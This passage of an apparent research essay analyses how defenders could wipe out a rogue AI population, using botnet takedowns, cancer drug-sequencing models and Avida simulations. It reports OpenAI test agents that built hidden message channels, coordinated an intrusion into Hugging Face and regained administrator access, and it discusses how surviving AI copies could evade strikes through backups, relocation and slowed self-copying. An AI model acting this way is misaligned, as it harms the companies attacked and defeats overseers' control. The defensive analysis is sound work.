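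None of these four systems changes its weights. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, does change them, so it could remove a weakness that all copies of the model share. It also needs more hardware. One A100 chip is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, but a common way of updating every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. That is about 430 gigabytes for this model, or at least six H100 chips. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less, so fine-tuning might still be possible for a few survivors.

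Training a new model from scratch would be far beyond most depleted populations, but downloading one is much easier. A public model the size of Qwen3.5-122B (119 gigabytes) takes about 16 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Survivors with suitable chips could replace their weights in less time than a serious attempt at fine-tuning would take.

Improved tools often work with the new model too. When Liu and colleagues moved a set of tools developed with Qwen to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved rose from 45% to 75%. An agent from another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench after a switch to GPT-5, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). But the benefit can nearly disappear. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved their best Polyglot agent to two Claude models, it solved only about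 one percentage point more tasks than the original agent.

Replacing the model would disrupt a second strike designed to exploit a weakness in the old model's weights, unless the new model had the same weakness.

### Duplicated searches and failed changes

A hundred copies of one model, with similar information about an attack, might settle on the same few responses rather than try a hundred different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when they counted models' metaphors for time, about 80% of which used a river.

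If the 100 survivors search only as effectively as ten independent ones, *N* in the formula falls to 10. With *u* still at one in a hundred, the chance of rescue drops from 86% to about 18%. An average correlation as low as 0.09 would make 100 copies equivalent to about ten, according to the formula Kohli used for models' errors, and Kohli measured 0.391 between different models. Those figures come from mistakes on questions, though, so they may not apply to searches for a way to survive.

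The 18% figure also depends on the other 90 copies contributing nothing. If ten copies had the same good idea and all acted on it, they would be less likely to fail through bad luck than one copy. The true chance would then be between 18% and 86%.

A population can also organise its search to avoid duplication. Weng and colleagues choose which agents to develop by multiplying each agent's performance by the square root of its novelty, measured by how much the tasks it solves differ from those its four most similar rivals solve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that always developing the best agent led to a final SWE-bench score of 39.7%, compared with 50.0% when weaker agents also had a chance of being developed. Some variety therefore makes self-improvement work better, so a capable population has a reason to preserve it.

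Many self-modifications damage the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the agents produced kept the basic ability to edit code. Without the archive of earlier agents, 32.5% did, and the final SWE-bench score was 23%. If 100 survivors each rewrote their own code once, with no tests and no spare copies, about half might lose the ability to make further changes. The experiment used a model from 2024, so newer ones would probably fail less often.

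Survivors can reduce this risk by testing each change on a duplicate, but they may not have the computing power to run one. Testing also takes most of the budget in these experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A population that has just lost most of its machines would have to either make fewer changes or test them less and accept more risk.

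Communication also speeds up repairs. In five trials, Weng and colleagues damaged an agent's code. When the agent could learn from a healthy partner, it fixed the damage in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five rounds when it worked alone. Defenders who cut the survivors off from one another might slow both their repairs and the spread of new ideas.

AIs can also learn much more from a benchmark than from a strike. A benchmark gives the same task repeatedly and reports whether each attempt succeeded. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures even saw the hidden tests. After a strike, the copies that know most about what went wrong are usually no longer running. A survivor may not know why it survived, and if it guesses wrong, it may not get a second attempt.

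Ren and colleagues describe an early example of this difficulty. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a person who judged the results and discarded bad rules. Current language models can do much more of this judging themselves, but they tend to favour their own output, so a copy might keep a change that made it worse.

Some survivors may also have to start from old backups. A backup contains only what the system had learned when it was saved. If that was before the first strike, the restored copy will contain nothing about the strike, and the same action may work on it again. Copies can limit this loss by saving their notes often, since notes are tiny compared with weights. But the restored copy must be able to find the recent notes, and defenders may have seized the storage account that held them.

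### Whether one adaptable copy needs a diverse population

In biology, *plasticity* means that one set of genes can produce different traits in different conditions, as may happen in the marbled crayfish. If every copy of an AI system can likewise adapt its behaviour well enough without changing its weights, the population might not need members that already differ.

Plasticity can fail to rescue a biological population, partly because the right response may come too late. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* models a mutant gene whose carriers can have either a helpful or a harmful trait, which their offspring partly inherit. Whether the mutation rescues the population depends critically on the mutation rate and on the first carrier's trait. Until it switches, a carrier that starts with the harmful trait is more likely to die than to reproduce. Similarly,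 the ability to find a safer server does not help an AI copy if defenders stop it before it moves.

When copies can adapt perfectly, having more survivors still makes the population more likely to last, even if the extra copies add no variety. Suppose a lone survivor immediately finds a behaviour that lets its line grow by 10% per generation. By Tanaka and Wahl's method, that line would still die out by chance about 82% of the time. With 20 identical survivors that all find the same behaviour, the chance that every line dies out falls to about 2%.

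Adaptability also can't replace differences that copies need to have before an attack starts. If defenders cut the power to a data centre, the copies there have no time to respond, while copies running elsewhere survive even if they are no cleverer. Likewise, an input that makes a particular model shut down at once gives it no time to adapt, but different models could survive.

A slower attack gives the copies more time to modify themselves. If defenders cancel logins one provider at a time, the remaining copies may notice the first cancellations and then move elsewhere or create new logins. A thousand copies of one model might then behave like a diverse population, provided they don't all move to the same place. Defenders would do better to prepare the cancellations in advance and make them all at once.

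## What happened when software populations were struck

Police and technology companies have planned many shutdowns and carried each one out all at once, though never against a rogue AI population. They usually target a *botnet*, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Two other kinds of evidence are closer to the rogue AI case in some ways: a group of OpenAI agents that suffered several sudden losses in July 2026, and simulated extinctions of small programs that copy themselves and mutate.

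### Botnets

Emotet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to them. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers used to control the infected computers. German police then used those servers to send an update that removed Emotet from infected computers in April.

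In November 2021, about ten months after the strike, another botnet called TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The new version encrypted its communications differently. By March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries. People who still had the program rebuilt Emotet with help from another criminal network. It did not grow back from infected computers that the police had missed.

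Lumma, a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals, came back much faster. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between mid-March and mid-May 2025, and worked with law enforcement to take down about 2,300 of its web domains. When the US government seized two domains where customers logged in, the operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those a day later. By July, the security company Trend Micro was seeing about as many targeted accounts as before the takedown. Lumma's operators had mainly changed where they hosted it, relying less on the American company Cloudflare and more on other providers, including one in Russia.

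Lumma recovered from the attack on its servers, but its activity fell again that autumn after someone published personal details of its alleged developers and many customers moved to rival programs. The timing alone does not prove that publishing these details caused the decline.

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, never recovered from a 2014 takedown. The FBI estimated that year that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The infected computers passed orders to one another, so there was no single server to seize. In June, authorities in several countries redirected them to a server that the defenders controlled. About six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, but that nearly all the active ones were contacting only the defenders' server.

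A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared that July. It dropped the peer-to-peer design and instead checked a changing list of web addresses for commands, but it stayed far smaller than the original. The alleged leader remained free, but US prosecutors had publicly named him, which may have discouraged a serious attempt to rebuild. Nobody outside the group knows whether it did.

| Botnet | Reported size before | Time to return | Size afterwards | Main change |
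| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotet | 1.6 million computers over nine months | About 10 months | 130,000 computers after four months | Encryption |
| Lumma | 394,000 computers over two months | Weeks | Usual number of targeted accounts | Hosting |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | A new version after about six weeks | Far smaller | How it received orders |

The sizes are rough, and the counts of Emotet before and after the strike cover different periods, but the last column shows a fairly clear pattern. Each strike exploited a weakness that all the infected computers shared. The people behind the botnet then changed something that had made the strike possible, and they did so on their own computers, which the strike had not touched.

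A rogue AI population might not have operators like these, so its running copies would have to do the rebuilding themselves. They would also be harder to disable, because a copy that lost contact with the others could keep working. A computer infected with GameOver Zeus was useless to the criminals once it stopped receiving their orders, even though the program was still on it.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of two rounds of takedowns on websites that rent out attacks which flood a victim with internet traffic. Police seized 48 domains in December 2022, and more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, ten of which belonged to services that had returned after the first round. All the sites from this second round came back, typically within two days.

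The sites that came back did so quickly, but they attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks. The second seems to have had very little effect, but it was a poor test of extinction therapy because police repeated the same method and waited until the first round's effect had worn off.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

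Between 6 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents lost its shared messages, then many of its members, and finally its access to Hugging Face, the company it was attacking. The agents were not a rogue AI population, since OpenAI launched them and they did not copy themselves. The incident therefore can't show how fast a population regrows, but it does show how a group of nearly identical agents behaved after sudden losses.

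OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

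Since May, agents in earlier runs had been leaving each other messages in a software package store shared by OpenAI's research systems. Their activity crashed the store on 4 July. On 6 July OpenAI replaced it with a new one, which erased the messages. OpenAI also fixed the weakness that agents had used to gain control of the old store. The company was repairing a security problem, and its incident response leaders did not yet realise how important the messages were.

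OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 17:00 the next day, agents had set up a new message channel. At about 23:00, another agent set up a second one, unaware of the first. Three hours after the second channel's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

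Part of the explanation may be that the research model had learned to look for such channels. OpenAI trained it during the period when agents were using the old message store, and a later review found that training had reinforced improvised communication. If so, the rebuild on 6 July erased the messages but left the habit in the model's weights. Having so many copies of one model probably helped too, since an idea that occurs to one agent is likely to occur to others. METR thinks the agents also invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart. Nobody used the first mailbox, but the idea spread the second time.

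The agents took on different roles despite being alike. The founder of the second channel was running low on computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which can make a hundred copies search no better than ten. Other agents specialised in recruiting volunteers, often for experiments that put the volunteers' own tasks at risk.

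The agents varied much less in their most important decision, which was whether to join the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. METR reviewed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 hoped to learn about, or gain access to, the system that scored their tasks. Defenders who knew this in advance might have attracted most of the group with false information about the scoring system. One agent elsewhere in the records called the activity malicious and stayed out. These counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records.

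The agents also had some practice coping with losses. From 9 July, their working environments reset in unexplained waves. Each reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, and agents began saving notes on the message channel, where a reset could not erase them. When one agent deliberately tried to trigger a reset and never reported back, others concluded within about ten minutes that the test had ended that agent's run, and they warned everyone not to repeat it. So a group can learn from losing a member even if that member sends no explanation.

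But the agents were poor at working out what caused the resets. Several claimed to see a regular pattern and warned of waves that did not arrive. One eventually built a system that automatically recorded exactly when a reset happened, but METR's impression is that it revealed only a minor detail. This supports the earlier point that a strike gives survivors much less useful feedback than a benchmark does.

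The largest sudden loss came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs, and nobody seems to have intended this as a defence.

Activity fell sharply afterwards, from 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But the remaining agents were still dangerous. Late on 12 July they got into Hugging Face's internal network, and shortly after midnight they downloaded private source code. By 13 July at least one other agent had become an important coordinator.

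Losing the coordinators therefore did not stop the attack, which fits the idea that copies of one model can replace each other. It is harder to say how much the loss slowed the attack, because METR also attributes the decline to the agents' disappointment at finding little at Hugging Face that helped with their scores.

On 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Some did little in response. One saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another reported to the group that its login no longer worked. These agents had not recognised the lockout as a deliberate attack, so they had no reason to look for a way around it.

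The lockout protected Hugging Face, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards. On 13 July, agents gained administrator access to the rebuilt software store. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. METR also reports that a later wave of agents rediscovered the message channel and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages to prove who had written them.

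For most of this time, OpenAI was not trying to stop the group. The company did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July, it disabled 311 stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

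This is the closest thing to a series of strikes on AI agents, and it seems to have worked. But OpenAI owned the computers, had the records and controlled the weights, and it still missed one version of its own model for six days. Defenders who had to search other people's computers would presumably miss more.

### Extinctions in Avida

Avida is a simulated world of short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for space. Researchers use it to watch evolution happen quickly and to repeat the same extinction many times. *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (Yedid, 2007) compared the aftermath of a brief random killing with that of a long period of hardship.

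In Yedid's experiments, each world had room for 3,600 programs. A program could run faster if it evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions, each of which used up a particular resource. The resources for the two simplest functions came from outside. The rest were by-products of simpler functions, so programs that performed the harder functions depended on the simpler ones being performed, much as predators depend on plants through the animals they eat.

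Yedid ran 100 worlds for each treatment. Every world first evolved for 100,000 updates (an update is the time in which each program carries out about 30 instructions on average). The brief extinction then killed all but four programs, chosen at random from those that could still reproduce. The long extinction killed none directly but cut outside resources to a hundredth of their usual level for 5,000 updates. Both kinds of world then had another 100,000 updates to recover under normal conditions.

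The worlds reduced to four programs recovered markedly faster at every level of the food chain than the worlds that went through the long hardship. After the long hardship, activity took about 28,000 updates on average to recover at the lowest level and about 85,000 at the third. The top level, which consisted only of EQU, the hardest function, had not fully recovered when the experiment ended.

| Function | Worlds with it before the hardship | At the end of the hardship | After recovery |
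| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAND (simple) | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| OR (intermediate) | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| XOR (hard) | 88 | 9 | 61 |
| EQU (hardest) | 87 | 8 | 64 |

Of the 79 worlds that lost EQU, 52 evolved it again, taking anywhere from a few tens of updates to tens of thousands. The function often reappeared in programs whose ancestors had never had it.

The difference between the two extinctions depended partly on which programs survived. The hardship favoured programs that copied themselves quickly and did little else. When Yedid put survivors of the hardship into an empty world, they rebuilt the food chain more slowly than randomly chosen survivors did. Programs that already had short generations before the extinction also rebuilt it more slowly than the random survivors, though faster than the survivors of the hardship. Yedid concludes that adapting to scarcity made it harder for the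 programs to evolve the lost functions again.

Random killing reduced diversity much less. By the formula for random losses, four survivors keep 75% of a population's gene diversity on average, although they lose most of its rare variants. The survivors also needed only about ten doublings to fill the world again. Populations are in more danger when they stay very small. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, another Avida study, 47 of 100 populations kept at a size of ten died out over 250,000 generations because they accumulated harmful mutations.

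A simple count of types would have hidden much of the damage. Yedid also counted the types of program that could live together indefinitely, and found no clear difference on average between the two extinctions. This measure showed a delay in recovery after the hardship only when Yedid gave more weight to types higher in the food chain. Similarly, defenders who found five kinds of AI after a strike would not know whether any of them could still do what had made the population dangerous.

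Starving a rogue AI population of chips and money might therefore weaken it for longer than a sudden cull would. The fruit-fly experiment suggested the opposite, but its long crash was mild, whereas Yedid's hardship was severe and selected particular survivors. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, a related study, notes that a longer hardship may also kill more of the population, so the effects of its length and severity are hard to separate.

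The comparison with AI has two limits. First, Avida programs have no backups, whereas an AI short of chips could switch to a smaller model, store the larger one, and restore it when chips became available. Second, survivors of scarcity are good at living with scarcity, so if defenders starved the population first, a second strike that also relied on starving it could be less effective, much as cross-resistance protects cancer cells from a second drug.

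### Numbers and variety

The botnets and the Avida worlds both show that a population cut to small numbers can grow back. Lumma returned to about its usual level within weeks, and four programs were enough to restart an Avida world of 3,600. Most of the computers infected with GameOver Zeus remained infected after the criminals lost control of them, so counting infections would have overstated what the criminals still controlled. The July incident shows that a smaller group can still do serious damage, but it gives no information about regrowth because every new agent came from OpenAI.

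The evidence on variety depends on how easily each population could replace what it had lost. Botnet operators could rewrite the part of their system that had failed, and OpenAI's agents set up new message channels within about a day, although nearly all of them ran the same model. The Avida programs could replace what they had lost only through random mutation, and more than a third of the worlds still had no program that could perform EQU after 100,000 updates. Avida is therefore the most like a tumour of the three, and probably the least like a population of capable AI systems.

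## When a second strike would come soon enough

Police waited five months between their two rounds of action against the attack-for-hire websites, and most of the first round's effect had worn off by then. Cancer researchers have modelled how soon a second strike should follow the first, and what must be true of the survivors for it to succeed.

### The best moment in a tumour

Patil and colleagues divide a tumour's cells into four types: sensitive to both drugs, resistant only to drug 1, resistant only to drug 2, and resistant to both. Doctors give drug 1 for a time and then switch to drug 2. Drug 1 kills the sensitive cells and those resistant only to drug 2, so it removes some of the cells that could have kept the tumour alive after the switch.

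The chance that the tumour dies out is

e^(−π*M*),

where *M* is the expected number of cells that could start a rescue, and π is the chance that the line of one such cell survives its first few divisions. *M* has three parts: cells resistant to drug 2 that are still alive at the switch, cells that became resistant to both drugs before it, and cells that become resistant after it. Waiting shrinks the first part but gives the tumour more time to produce cells that resist both drugs.

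The table applies these equations to Patil and colleagues' standard tumour of a million cells, leaving out competition for space.

| Switch to drug 2 | Cells alive | Expected rescuers (*M*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 3, tumour shrinking | 37,000 | 1.05 |
| Day 7, low point | 2,100 | 0.02 |
| Day 15, tumour growing again | 37,000 | 0.29 |

The tumour is the same size on days 3 and 15, but on day 3 it still contains, on average, about one cell that drug 2 cannot kill. By day 15, drug 1 has killed nearly all such cells, and most of the remaining danger comes from cells that have since become resistant to both drugs.

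Patil and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model and in separate simulations. The best moment to switch is slightly before or after the low point, and a little late is usually better than early. But doctors should not wait until they can see the tumour again.

In a 2020 model from Gatenby's group, it was instead better to strike while the tumour was still shrinking, even long before its low point. Patil and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a strong Allee effect in the older model. Even fully resistant cells declined once the tumour was moderately smaller than its usual low point, so the second strike only had to shrink it below that threshold. Which model better fits a rogue AI population depends on whether the copies need one another to grow.

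### Drug strength and resistance

In Patil and colleagues' model, the best possible chance of extinction is about 99% with two strong drugs and about 94% with a weak first drug and a strong second one. But the weak first drug can let doctors switch at a wider range of tumour sizes before the low point, because the tumour takes longer to shrink to any given size and more of the cells resistant to drug 2 have died by then.

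That advantage disappears if resistance does not slow a cell's growth, or if no cells resist drug 2 at the start. Starting without such cells also makes early switching much safer. If resistance does not slow growth, extinction is usually less likely, and with two weak drugs the tumour never gets small enough for a high chance of extinction.

In the model, the chance of success also depends on the tumour's starting size. Switching treatments at the low point gives a 95% chance of extinction if the tumour starts with no more than about 7 million cells, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as a single treatment could eradicate with the same reliability. Above 100 million cells, the chance never exceeds 40%. Many metastatic cancers are far larger than that, so they would probably need more than two strikes.

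### Fifty simulated patients

Dabi, Brown and colleagues tested the timing differently in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*. They simulated 50 patients who differed in how often their cancer cells became resistant and how many cells the drugs killed. Each patient's disease followed one fixed course until the second drug. They tried every possible switching time and simulated the rest of the disease 100 times for each.

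For about 70% of patients, at one of the mutation rates tested, switching drugs at the tumour's low point gave a chance of extinction within three percentage points of the best available. In some of the other patients, a few cells resistant to drug 2 were still alive at the low point, and switching then almost always failed. Continuing drug 1 for at least one more cell cycle removed those cells and made success much more likely, even though the tumour had started to grow again.

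In a larger set of simulations, whether the tumour died out depended strongly on variation among its cells. When no cell resisted drug 2 at the best switching time, the tumour died out in 99% of runs. When resistant cells made up no more than 0.1% of the tumour, it died out in 6% of runs, and when they were more common, it never died out. Whether any cell was resistant also predicted the outcome better than the tumour's size did.

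The contrast would probably be weaker in a patient. The simulated tumours began treatment with about a million cells, and a single resistant cell makes up 0.1% of a 1,000-cell remnant. A real tumour could contain resistant cells at much lower frequencies, and their lines might die out by chance. Still, the result supports a central claim of extinction therapy, that the first strike has to both reduce numbers and remove the variants that would survive the second.

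Dabi and colleagues found that the stronger drug should go first. In one comparison, making the first drug weaker cut the chance of extinction from about 81% to 61%, while making the second drug weaker barely changed it. Resistance carries no fitness penalty in their model, which probably explains why a weak first drug does worse there than in Patil and colleagues' model. Their model may also be the better guide to AI, because surviving copies need not be slower than the rest.

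### Cross-resistance

Cross-resistance lowers the chance of success for every schedule, but more for some than for others. Dabi and colleagues compared giving two drugs one after the other with giving both at once at half the dose each. When a single mutation gave half-strength protection against both drugs, the sequence eradicated 63% of tumours and the combination 10%.

The sequence did better because cells competed during the first treatment. Cells with full resistance to drug 1 survived it more often than cells with partial resistance to both drugs, so the partly resistant cells became rarer before drug 2 began. When resistance to both drugs was close to full, drug 1 no longer selected against the cells that had it, and both schedules usually failed.

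A sustained first strike on AI copies might work in a similar way. If some copies are only fairly well hidden, a single sweep would miss many of them, but a search that continued for days would find more. A second strike that also relied on searching would then have fewer to miss. To reach copies that no search can find, defenders need a second strike that doesn't depend on knowing where the copies are, such as freezing a shared wallet or placing a harmful input somewhere the copies will read it.

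In the simulations without cross-resistance, combining the treatments beat even a well-timed sequence at all but the lowest doses tested. Doctors may still have to use a sequence because the combination would be too toxic. Defenders with two independent strikes ready have less reason to space them out. If one stops 99% of copies and the other 95%, using both at once on 10,000 copies leaves about five, with no time for regrowth in between.

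Sometimes defenders could not do that. For example, shutting down the internet would keep copies from reading an input meant to disable them. The second strike might also depend on something the first one uncovers, such as a list of logins on a seized machine. In those cases defenders need to know how long they can safely wait.

### The available window

A tumour shrinks for days while a drug works, but a population of AI copies is smallest immediately after a sudden shutdown. Delaying the second strike helps only if the first is still removing copies that would survive the second. Otherwise, the delay gives the survivors time to multiply and change.

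A second strike comes soon enough if defenders can detect the survivors, prepare and act before the survivors either regrow to a safe size or produce a variant that can survive the strike. The time until either happens is the *available window*.

A safe size is one at which the second strike would probably fail even if every copy had the weakness it exploits. If copies depend on one another, it could be the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Otherwise it depends on how reliable the strike is. Suppose the strike misses one vulnerable copy in 1,000 by chance, perhaps because the copy is offline at the time. It is then as likely as not to miss at least one of about 700 copies. If *N* copies survive and their number doubles every *T* days, they reach that size after

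*T* log₂(700/*N*) days.

For the other time, let *u* be the chance per day that a copy changes in a way that protects it from the second strike. A growing population produces such variants faster and faster, and the chance that at least one has appeared reaches one half after

*T* log₂[1 + (ln 2)²/(*uNT*)] days.

Nobody has measured *u* for AI copies. The examples below set it at one in 1,000, which is at least 16 times the mutation rates in Dabi and colleagues' main simulations. But the AI populations are much smaller than the simulated tumours, so they have fewer members that could change.

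### Four kinds of remnant

Suppose the first strike leaves either 10 copies or 300, their number doubles every day, and each type of copy has a 5% chance of resisting the second strike. In a uniform population, all the copies are the same type, so either all of them resist or none do. In a varied population, each survivor of the first strike is a different type, and their chances of resisting are independent.

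| Survivors | Time to 700 copies | Time until a new resistant variant is as likely as not | Available window | Chance that a strike after two days stops every copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, uniform | 6.1 days | 5.6 days | 5.6 days | 87% |
| 300, uniform | 1.2 days | 1.4 days | 1.2 days | 8% |
| 10, varied | 6.1 days | 5.6 days | 5.6 days, or none if a copy already resists | 55% |
| 300, varied | 1.2 days | Already present | None | Almost zero |

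These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of AI replication and found that neither had shown AI continuing to replicate without human help against realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and evade detection.

The average copy is equally vulnerable in all four cases, but the uniform remnants are easier to wipe out. Ten uniform copies have a 95% chance of all lacking resistance at the start. For ten varied copies, the chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and for 300 varied copies, it is less than one in a million.

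The uniform population is also the riskier one to attack. In the 5% of cases where it resists the second strike, every copy survives, and repeating the strike would not help, however few copies there were. The same strike on 300 varied copies would nearly always leave survivors, but only about 15, and a third, different strike might eliminate them. So defenders facing a uniform population should test the second strike more thoroughly beforehand and have an alternative ready that exploits a different weakness.

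The 5% figure also holds only if surviving the first strike gives no protection against the second. If both strikes relied on the same list of known servers, the second would miss the same servers as the first, regardless of timing.

The windows also depend heavily on how often copies find protective changes and how fast they multiply. If one copy in 100 found a protective change each day, the window would shrink from 5.6 days to about 2.5 for 10 uniform survivors, and to about five hours for 300. If the survivors instead doubled every three hours, as they might under the easy conditions of the Palisade tests, the window would be about 18 hours for 10 uniform survivors and under four hours for 300.

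Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, which is longer than any of these windows. The Hugging Face attack shows that the process can be slow even for a company investigating its own agents. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison describes what followed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face logins that its own investigation had found. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

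Defenders who had just carried out a first strike would be more alert than that. But if they began designing the second strike only after finding survivors, they would probably miss a window of a few days. So they would need to prepare the second strike before the first, and arrange in advance any legal permission and help from other companies it required.

### A stored copy that restarts later

All four cases leave out stored copies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hidden file survives both strikes and that a person or automatic program starts it a month later. The chance of permanently eliminating the 10 uniform copies then falls from 87% to about 61%, and striking sooner would not reduce the risk from the hidden file.

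A restart gives defenders a new window to strike, which opens when the file starts running. A single copy that doubles daily takes about 9.4 days to reach 700 copies, so this window could be longer than the original one if defenders are still watching. The second strike should also work, because the restarted copy is the same model, unless something has warned or changed it.

Defenders therefore have a reason to stay ready to repeat a second strike that worked. Publishing exactly how it worked could help other people protect their systems, but a restarted copy of the AI could also learn from the details what to avoid.

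### Striking without seeing the low point

Doctors probably can't detect a tumour at its smallest, and growth just after that point is so slight that they may not recognise it until much later. Patil and colleagues suggest estimating the right time for the second strike from how fast the tumour shrank, or tracking a blood marker such as PSA in prostate cancer. If neither is practical, doctors could use simulated trials to choose one schedule for every patient in a group.

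Dabi and colleagues tested the effect of doctors switching treatments somewhat late. If they switched once the tumour had grown 10% from its minimum, the chance of extinction was over 90%. If they waited until it had grown 150%, the chance was still about 80%. A delay may be riskier with AI. Growth of 150% takes only about 1.3 doublings, or 32 hours at one doubling a day, and the survivors might be able to modify themselves far more often than cells mutate.

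Unlike doctors, defenders know when a sudden first strike ended, so they know roughly when the population was smallest without having to observe it. But they may not know how many copies survived, where those copies are, or whether they share the weakness that the second strike exploits.

They could respond by striking again on a fixed schedule, without waiting for evidence of survivors. If each strike has a probability *p* of finishing the population, and the probability stays the same, the chance of success after *n* strikes is

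1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* that this formula was a good approximation in a model that alternated two antibiotics. If *p* were 0.55, three switches would succeed about 91% of the time.

Their model also shows how easily *p* can change. In one example, 95 of 97 bacteria resisted only the current antibiotic, and switching to the other one gave a 55% chance of extinction. Adding one bacterium that resisted both reduced the chance to 26%. A longer series of switches eradicated more populations, but the surviving populations were more likely to contain bacteria resistant to both drugs.

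Switching too quickly also failed. The treatment relied on *collateral sensitivity*, in which resistance to one drug makes a cell more vulnerable to the other, so the second drug became more effective only after resistant bacteria had taken over. A first strike could conceivably put AI copies in a similar position. If it closed every data centre to them, the survivors might all move to household devices, and defenders could prepare an attack on those devices. The defenders would then have to wait for the move to finish, contrary to the usual advice to strike quickly. Waiting makes sense only if the copies are easier to attack there.

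For most AI populations, striking repeatedly on a schedule seems better than waiting for a visible relapse, but only if each strike does little harm to bystanders and differs from the others. Cutting power to data centres every few days would harm many people who had nothing to do with the AI. Repairing software flaws that the copies use to spread, or cancelling accounts they have used before, would do much less harm and might be worthwhile even if no copies were left.

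Defenders would also have to decide when to stop. If a single surviving copy remained and the number of copies doubled daily, there would be about 1,000 after ten days. If defenders would notice a population of that size, ten days without detecting one would be good evidence that nothing was growing at that rate. It would be much weaker evidence against a survivor that was deliberately limiting how much it copied itself, and no evidence against a stored copy that nobody had run yet.
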